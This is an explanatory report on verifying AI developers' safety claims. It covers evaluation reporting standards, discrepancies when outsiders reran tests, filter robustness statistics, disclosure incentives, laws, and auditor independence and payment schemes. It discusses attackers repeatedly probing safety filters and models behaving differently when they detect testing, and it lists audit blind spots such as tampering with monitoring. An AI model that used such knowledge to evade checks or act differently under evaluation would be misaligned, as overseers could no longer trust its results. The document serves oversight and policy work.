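STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and research groups. Its 28 criteria go beyond the six details above. For example, the developer should report a sample question and answer, the variation between runs, the scores of human experts, and the results that would have changed its conclusion. If some details might help an attacker, the developer can leave them out of the report, provided it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body. STREAM grades only the report, so a developer could meet every criterion by fully describing a useless test.

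In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, which they helped write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, but seven of the criteria went unmet in all three. None gave a sample question, described its instructions and tools in full, or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the low marks show which information is missing, not that companies ignored a standard.

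Without context, readers can miss what a result means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The human scores on one test came from a harder version, so that comparison is rough.

Small tests also give imprecise scores. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. A score of 60 percent on a test that size would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, which is too wide to show whether the model is above or below most thresholds.

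Governments are also writing guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft in early 2026, and its notice about the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft and comes from a network of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they run a test, and record every change to the method and its effect on the results.

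However, the network's guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, AI agents, or how a model tends to behave, and STREAM does not cover attempts to break safeguards. The standards are therefore most developed for measuring how much a model could help an attacker. A funder of safety work also needs to know how well the developer has prevented such help.

Most published test results leave out information needed to rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and checked whether they included the few settings needed for a rerun, such as the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers supplied none of these settings,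 and the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of them. The collection covers all kinds of benchmarks, so it describes general reporting habits more than safety testing.

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. Several evaluation groups have since adopted a standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts and testing conditions, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

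### A claim about Claude Opus 5

Developers publish most of their safety claims in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic makes three linked claims in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. It says that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release. It also says that it had judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, meaning the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and that Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties".

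| Claim | What an outsider can confirm | What an outsider cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 | How the two models compare on any public test | Which tests should count towards "overall", and what Fable 5 can do without its safeguards |
| Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk | Whether Anthropic's published evidence supports this | How the model behaved inside Anthropic, and what risk the company would call low instead of very low |
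| Opus 5 has no new concerning properties | That the claim is false, by finding a counterexample | That the claim is true, or what Anthropic saw and judged unimportant |

The first claim may be harder to check than it seems, even though customers can use both models. Anthropic releases models of Fable's class in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, explains that the general version has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and hacking. An outsider who gives Fable a biology test may therefore be measuring its safeguards instead of its knowledge.

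A comparison of two rates is easier to repeat. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was less likely than its GPT-5.6 Sol model to violate safety and security restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). An outsider could run both models and count the violations, but would need the scenarios OpenAI used, and companies revise their tests. Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

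Some claims are more believable because they are inconvenient for the developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability, and OpenAI strengthened its protections as a result. A developer has little reason to invent a finding that brings it extra work, although this finding also advertises the model's power.

System cards can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally said that one test had a limit of one million tokens, the units of text that models process. Six days later, Anthropic corrected the card to say that the token budget was unlimited. Anyone who had repeated the test with the published limit before the correction might have obtained a lower score and wrongly blamed the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that the company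 changed a commitment covering "all future models" above a certain capability to cover "all future frontier models", to match what it had originally promised. A funder should keep a dated copy of any card it bases a payment on, because the developer might later defend a different version.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects three cases in which a different method made a model look much more capable than a company had reported. It describes the cases as "cherry-picked", so they show how much a result can change but can't be used to estimate how much it usually changes.

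The best documented case concerns Meta. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) published a set of hacking tests for language models and concluded that the models, in their present state, were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated some of the tests. Meta's researchers had given each model a program and required an answer without any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason, run code and inspect the program as it ran, and the score on one set of tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

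That score was for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so the case shows that Meta's method was weak. It doesn't show that Meta understated the abilities of its own models. Glazunov and Brand also separated the effect of the tools from the effect of extra attempts.

| GPT-4 Turbo's score | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's method, repeated by Google | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With tools and room to reason | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

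Extra attempts alone raised the score to 0.20, and better conditions alone raised it to 0.71. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to find and exploit a flaw, its score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. In another set of tests, they found that some problems had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, so the higher score had overstated the model's ability.

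In the second case, Anthropic tested its Claude 3.6 Sonnet model on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. According to Stein-Perlman, the model scored 0.21, although METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had earlier obtained 0.51 with the same model on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the new model Anthropic was assessing, scored 0.24. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the older model was thus ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why. The result mattered because, according to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic claimed to have shown that the newer model could not do software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

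In the third case, the score changed without a new test. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Repetition alone can produce a change of that size. For example, a model that solves a task 15 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. The lower figure is the relevant one unless the user can make several attempts and easily recognise a correct answer.

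The question format can also conceal progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of practical virology in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit that designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio used that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, as Reed and colleagues describe. A funder that relied on OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one.

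More recent evidence suggests that organisations often report different scores for the same measurement. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than their 5 percent threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the comparison does not account for sampling error. For 98.2 percent of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Independent reports were more common for safety benchmarks than for tests of general ability or of agents.

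A funder that rewards developers for test results should set aside money to repeat those tests, and should choose the settings itself. It can also keep the questions secret. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Even a well-run test has limits, because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

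### Claims about safeguards

Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, and claims it stops 99 percent of attacks. Someone who makes one attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 has a 63 percent chance, and someone who makes 300 has a 95 percent chance. The claim means little unless the developer also reports how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were and how long they had.

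A perfect result can also be weak evidence. If an examiner makes 300 attempts to defeat a filter and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Attackers also share what works, so a single method that defeats the filter every time may matter more than the average success rate. The examiner should therefore report the most successful method she found and how long she took to find it.

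She also has to test the filter on harmless requests, because a developer could block every attack by making the model refuse to discuss biology at all. And she needs to test the model's knowledge of weapons with the filter off, because a developer that published only scores with the filter on could make a model look harmless until someone found a way past the filter.

The safeguards must also remain in place after the developer collects its reward. An examiner could open ordinary customer accounts during the year and repeat a sample of the attacks without warning the developer. If 5 percent of these attacks succeeded in June, compared with 1 percent before launch, the funder would have grounds to stop payment.

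### When silence is bad news

If a seller can prove the quality of its product at no cost, buyers will assume the worst of any seller that stays silent, so nearly all sellers will disclose. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. If it held for AI developers, a funder could skip much of the work of checking their claims by letting them compete to disclose.

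Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and the funder pays more for a higher score. Each developer can prove its score or withhold it.

| Developers still silent | Average the funder expects of them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Each time a developer discloses its score, those that stay silent look worse. Economists call this process unravelling. Eventually the funder knows every score without having required anyone to publish.

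Now suppose that nobody can check the scores. The developer with 10 can announce 90 just as easily as the developer that earned it, and so can all the others. A funder that knows this will treat any developer announcing 90 as if it had the average score, 50, so the developer that really earned 90 will receive no more than the worst one. It then has no financial reason to do the work behind its score. The funder learns nothing from silence either, because a silent developer could have announced 90 whatever its real score.

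Unravelling can fail even when scores are verifiable, because a silent developer may not have run the test. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that half of developers have no score. The funder can't assume the worst of silence, since many silent developers have no score to disclose. Developers with scores below about 41 therefore stay silent, because the funder would estimate their score at about 41 if they said nothing. A developer that expects a bad result can also decline to run the test, so that it has no result to conceal.

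Buyers may not be suspicious enough of missing information for the argument to work. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Makers of low-fat dressings had already labelled them, but many makers of high-fat ones had not. The fattiest dressings lost sales after labels became compulsory, so some buyers had evidently not treated a missing label as a warning. A funder of safety work would be better informed than a shopper, but it can avoid the problem by listing the tests that every claimant must run and publish.

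### What developers disclose

Many AI models have no published safety results of their own. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express reports that only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those 31 had one by launch. SemiAnalysis counted tests for harmful output, privacy, resistance to attack and dangerous abilities, but not general statements that a company had made a model safe.

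The nine Chinese companies may have run tests privately, so the count measures only publication. It also relies on the companies' own results, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. The Chinese companies had no general legal duty to publish such tests, and most apparently saw little disadvantage in not publishing them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The two editions covered somewhat different companies and indicators, so part of the fall may not reflect a change in behaviour. Some companies supplied their own information, and the researchers gathered public information about the others.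 A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not anyone has confirmed it, so a funder that rewarded high scores would be paying for openness rather than safety.

The AI Safety Index is an attempt to judge safety itself. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published the index's latest edition in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

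The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, and on a survey that five of the nine companies completed. All three companies that failed were among the four that did not complete the survey. This roughly fits the unravelling argument, but the grades can't show whether those companies were less safe or the reviewers had less evidence in their favour. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies like itself that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. According to Axios, several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns may affect how strictly they grade, but don't explain why they ranked one company above another.

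### Disclosure duties in California, New York and the European Union

Laws now require the largest developers to disclose some of this information. The strictest requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply to companies that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they set danger thresholds and what they do when a model crosses one. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The Act doesn't require them to publish the test settings or the number of attempts, so a company could comply without giving others enough information to repeat its tests.

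A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. A funder could make access to that full version a condition of its reward.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That penalty alone would not deter a developer from making a false statement that helped it obtain a $25 million reward, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The funder would also need its own right to repayment and a larger penalty.

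New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes duties similar to those in California's law, after amendments brought the two closer. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Gallagher argues that both laws let companies set their own standards and check their own compliance, because neither provides for independent verification. A company that writes a vague framework is therefore likely to find it easy to follow.

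The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models. NAAIMES notes that the Code requires evaluations to show that a result is sound, holds outside the test, and can be reproduced by others. These requirements are closer to what a funder needs than those of SB 53, but the full reports go to the regulator, not the public. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a Commission request.

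### Enforcement against misleading claims

Consumer protection law can apply to safety claims that no AI law covers. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised that the software's "severe hallucination rate", the rate of serious invented statements, was less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and misleading, and settled with the company in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such a measure, it would either explain what the measure meant and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it.

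To be 95 percent confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. It would also need a definition of "severe" that two doctors would apply the same way, since reclassifying a few errors as minor could change the result.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. For claims about health or safety, it generally expects scientific tests that experts in the field would accept as reliable. Under this rule, an enforcer can win a case by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence, without having to prove what the true figure was.

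In 2025, the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, the company had developed the tool mainly for academic writing, and independent tests on other text found it 53 percent accurate, barely better than chance. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a safeguard only on attacks written in English and then describing it as effective in general.

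When a company first makes a misleading claim, the FTC usually obtains an order that forbids the company from repeating it, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Relying on the FTC is therefore a slow way to protect public money. The agency also deals mainly with claims that influence customers, so it might never pursue an inflated figure in a confidential application for a reward. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but this does not mean it has found that any of them made a false claim.

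### Whether liability makes developers accurate or silent

A developer that can be punished for a false claim may check its claims more carefully, or it may make fewer of them. American shareholder lawsuits provide evidence of both responses. The accounting researcher Douglas Skinner found in 1994 that companies gave investors early warning of about 25 percent of quarterly results with large negative surprises, compared with less than 10 percent of other results. He argued that managers gave these warnings to avoid shareholder lawsuits accusing them of hiding bad news.

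In 2009, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk published a study of companies that had faced 827 lawsuits over their disclosures. The companies disclosed less afterwards, especially information they could later be held responsible for. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology companies issued more forecasts after a 1995 act of Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over them.

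The findings are compatible because liability for hiding bad news encouraged companies to speak, while liability for predictions that might turn out wrong encouraged them to keep quiet. A claim that a model poses little risk is partly a prediction, so strict liability for it would probably lead developers to publish less. Developers already know how many attempts they made in a test, so punishing false statements about that number is less likely to discourage disclosure.

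There is less evidence from AI, and it mostly suggests caution. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards. The company kept its detailed commitments in the voluntary policy, where breaking them would not breach the framework that the law enforces. A company that feared liability for its promises would be expected to do this, but Gallagher writes as a critic and the company may have had other reasons. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk whichever document contains them, so the law still partly covers the voluntary policy.

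Attaching consequences to a test result can also distort it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have forced the company to slow down. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A reward for passing a test would create the same pressure.

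A funder can reduce the pressure to hide bad results by penalizing concealment more than failure. Suppose a developer can earn $15 million for running and publishing an agreed set of tests, and another $10 million for passing them. If it reports a failure, it still receives the $15 million. If it hides the failure and the funder finds out, it has to return the full $25 million and pay a penalty. The developer should also be able to correct an honest mistake without penalty if it reports the mistake before the funder finds it.

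## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

A developer that would lose money by reporting a bad result has a reason to want a lenient auditor. If it also chooses and pays the auditor, it can get leniency without a bribe, because the auditor knows she could lose next year's contract if her report is harsh. A funder that writes precise definitions and severe penalties can still waste its money if the auditor has a reason to approve the developer's claims.

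### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Many plants hire and pay a private firm to do it. The plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

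*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. The sample included all 473 plants that were required to hire a private auditor in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, entered the new system, and the rest continued as before.

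In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept her. They paid her a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy. They ranked auditors by how far their readings differed from the repeat readings, and paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter, which kept the average fee at 45,000 rupees.

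Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they probably looked less suspicious than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

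The plants also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an accurate report. A safety audit can change a developer's behavior in the same way only if the funder withholds money when the auditor finds a false claim.

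Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that pay for accuracy had a separate effect in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part needs the others. If the fee rises but nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep the extra money and accept a side payment from the plant. If the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors known for leniency will win business despite the repeat checks. And an auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is little help to a funder that can afford only one change.

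Much of the system could work for AI. Even with only a dozen developers and a handful of qualified auditors, a funder can assign auditors at random, as long as it excludes those with a conflict of interest. A second examiner can rerun a test on a saved copy of the model, or classify the same sample of projects without seeing the first examiner's answers. But when an auditor judges that a model poses "very low" risk, there is no correct measurement to compare with that judgment. If the funder paid auditors for agreeing with the second examiner on such questions, they would learn to give the answer they expected from the examiner. A funder should therefore pay for accuracy only on findings that someone can measure again.

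### Rating agencies and the banks that paid them

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay debts, and the borrower or bank that issues the debt usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid agencies to rate them. If an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank could go to a more compliant agency, according to the policy analyst Scholl in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. A strict agency lost business immediately, while penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

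Two studies from 2011, which Duflo and colleagues cite, give more direct evidence that the payments biased the ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams that judged the same kind of complex debt at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. So the agency had people who could judge the debt well, but their judgement did not determine the ratings it sold. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

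Reformers have mostly changed the terms of payment without changing who pays. In 2008, New York's attorney general made the credit rating agencies agree to collect their fees upfront. This prevents a bank from withholding the fee because it got a bad rating, but the agency still wants the bank's next job. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created a body in 2002 to supervise the auditors of public companies, but rejected a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors.

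An AI auditor could depend even more on her clients. If her only clients were five developers paying equal fees, each would provide 20 percent of her income. Rules in other industries typically treat 10 or 15 percent from one client as a threat to independence. She might need a higher limit, or work outside the small group of leading developers.

### What different levels of audit can establish

An independent auditor can still miss a false claim if she has too little time or access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing.

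| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents |
| Moderate | Months | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; computing records; staff in several departments | Sloppy work; selective reporting of results | Problems outside her sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
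| High | Several years | All models and training data; safety-related messages; any decision or employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; tests of the chips; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small hidden jobs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

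After a limited audit, the auditor could say, for example, that in three weeks she found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a moderate audit, she could say that she had repeated the developer's own tests and that the developer had followed its release procedure. After a high-level audit, she could say that the developer had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

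Higher levels of audit require more independence from the auditor. For a limited audit, she must disclose her conflicts of interest. For a moderate one, she must also have other sources of income, publish the terms of her contract and wait a set period before moving between auditing and the industry. At the high level, someone other than the developer must pay her. At the very high level, several independently chosen teams check the same company, probably with government involvement.

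Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a limited audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a reward of $25 million, a limited audit would cost about 1 to 2 percent of the reward and a moderate one at least 4 percent. Even several million dollars might be worth spending if it stopped a few false claims for rewards of $25 million.

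Nobody can yet carry out the deeper audits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered limited audits achievable and expected moderate ones to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies invested in common methods and in protecting their secrets. They described high-level audits as at least very difficult and very high-level audits as infeasible. With enough investment, they thought the high level might become possible in early 2027 and the very high level in late 2027.

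At that time, outside evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks with a model, and often had only days. They almost never saw training data or the model's inner workings. In the trials with the deepest access, they received some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without safeguards and one staff interview. In one case, METR read the full version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the developer's redactions were reasonable. A funder could ask an auditor to do the same.

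For a spending claim, a limited audit adds little to the developer's signed statement, because the auditor accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it. In a moderate audit, she could find relabelled projects in her sample if she recognised them. But neither audit is likely to expose a developer that carefully invents records. Until deeper audits are possible, a funder has to rely on penalties and whistleblowers to deter that kind of fraud.

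An audit can also be correct about what the auditor examined but misleading about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might confirm that a developer's main chatbot has strong safeguards while the company's engineers use a more capable model with none. Or the developer might change a filter a week after the audit. A funder that pays for the safety of a whole company should therefore require the audit to cover internal models and the certificate to lapse when the developer makes a major change.

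The shortage of experts makes strict independence difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people at specialised organisations evaluate the most advanced AI, and many experts own shares in the companies that build it. They propose that a lead auditor should own no shares in the developer she audits, while other team members should at least disclose theirs. They also want a public register of such interests and an oversight body that can inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

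### Paying for violations, or for the absence of missed ones

To discourage an auditor from hiding problems, a funder could pay her a bounty for each one she finds. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) explain in *Both Eyes Open* how this can backfire. They model a market in which the government licenses private regulators to check AI developers. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools for detecting unsafe work. The developers see its decision and then choose whether to be careful.

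Suppose that good tools cost a regulator $1 million and let it catch an unsafe developer 60 percent of the time, and that it catches nobody without them. The government offers the regulator $1.2 million as either a bounty or a withdrawable payment. The regulator receives the bounty only if it catches an unsafe developer. It receives the withdrawable payment at the start but has to return it if it turns out to have missed one. The table gives the regulator's expected profit in millions of dollars, using the model's proportions.

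| How developers behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Withdrawable payment, good tools | Withdrawable payment, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the regulator has good tools | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Never careful | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

In the first row, good tools deter developers from cutting corners, so a regulator with good tools finds nothing and earns no bounty, however large the bounty is. The regulator stops paying for the tools, and developers notice and become careless. With the withdrawable payment, the regulator earns $200,000 if it buys the tools and nothing if it doesn't, so it buys them and developers stay careful.

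For this to work, the payment must exceed c/(1 − p²), where c is the extra cost of good tools and p is the chance that a regulator without them catches an unsafe developer. The chance is squared because developers compete in pairs, and the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both unsafe developers. If good tools cost an extra $1 million, the payment must exceed $1 million when p is zero and $1.33 million when p is 50 percent. It must be higher in the second case because a regulator with poor tools has some chance of keeping the money.

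The other two rows show the limits of the withdrawable payment. If developers are always careful, the regulator makes more money without tools, so it may become complacent and let carelessness return. If developers gain so much from cutting corners that even good regulators cannot deter them, a regulator that invests in tools loses money. Bova and colleagues simulated a market of 50 regulators and 50 developers that imitate their most successful peers. When careless developers worked 50 percent faster but had a 60 percent risk of disaster, many, but not all, regulators invested in good tools under the withdrawable payment. Under the bounty, regulators stopped investing in good tools.

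In the simulations, a detection rate of about 60 percent gave the best results. At higher rates, regulators also slowed developers when the risk was low and society would have preferred speed. Very generous payments had a similar drawback. Bova and colleagues found that these drawbacks matter much less when a disaster would mostly harm outsiders, which is the main concern with advanced AI.

The weakest assumption is that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed an unsafe developer. If it finds out only one time in ten, a regulator without tools usually keeps its payment, so the payment has to exceed $10 million to make the $1 million investment worthwhile. The government could instead keep the payment at $1.2 million and require the regulator to deposit almost $9 million, which it would forfeit if caught, but few nonprofit evaluators could afford that. If the government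 discovered half of the failures, a payment just above $2 million would be enough.

The repeat checks in Gujarat therefore solve a problem that the model leaves open. A funder could have a second examiner recheck a fifth of each auditor's work, and could take back part of the fee if the auditor had missed a clear overstatement. This would be much harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because a missed danger might come to light only years later, or never.

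Bova and colleagues add that bounties tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations, and warn that a reputation system can create the same problem. An auditor who wins prestige and work mainly by exposing developers gains little when her scrutiny deters a developer from misbehaving.

### The argument over private verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposes that the government set safety outcomes and license private "independent verification organisations" to certify developers that meet them. Developers that chose to take part would receive some protection from liability. A verifier that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose its licence. According to Scholl, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would separate technical facts from the political decision about what to require.

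Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar market, on which Bova and colleagues based their model. In that version, developers must use a private regulator, which can also punish them. Both proposals are attractive for their speed. Verifiers would compete to invent better and cheaper tests, while the government would need to judge only whether the verifiers were doing their job.

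Because developers choose their verifier, Scholl expects competition to lead each verifier to apply the minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as it can, as the rating agencies did. Customers may not object, because much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people who never bought it. Someone buying a house, by contrast, wants it to meet the fire code because she would be inside during a fire. Scholl also doubts that penalties would make verifiers careful. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000, and governments hesitate to destroy large accounting firms because so few exist.

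The proposals already include one answer to this, since a verifier that loses its licence loses its whole business. That is a larger penalty than the FTX accountants faced, and Bova and colleagues' model supports taking money away from regulators that miss unsafe work. But in the model the government must also discover those failures and pay regulators enough to make good work profitable, and a licence alone provides neither. If only three verifiers existed, officials would also be reluctant to withdraw a licence, because doing so would leave a third of the market without an auditor.

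Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. This objection seems too strong, because verifiers could still compete on accuracy. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned plants to each audit firm in proportion to its capacity. A funder could instead assign more developers to verifiers with better records in repeat checks, while still choosing which ones at random. With a flat fee, a verifier that invented a cheaper test would also keep the savings, and the repeat checks would discourage it from simply doing less.

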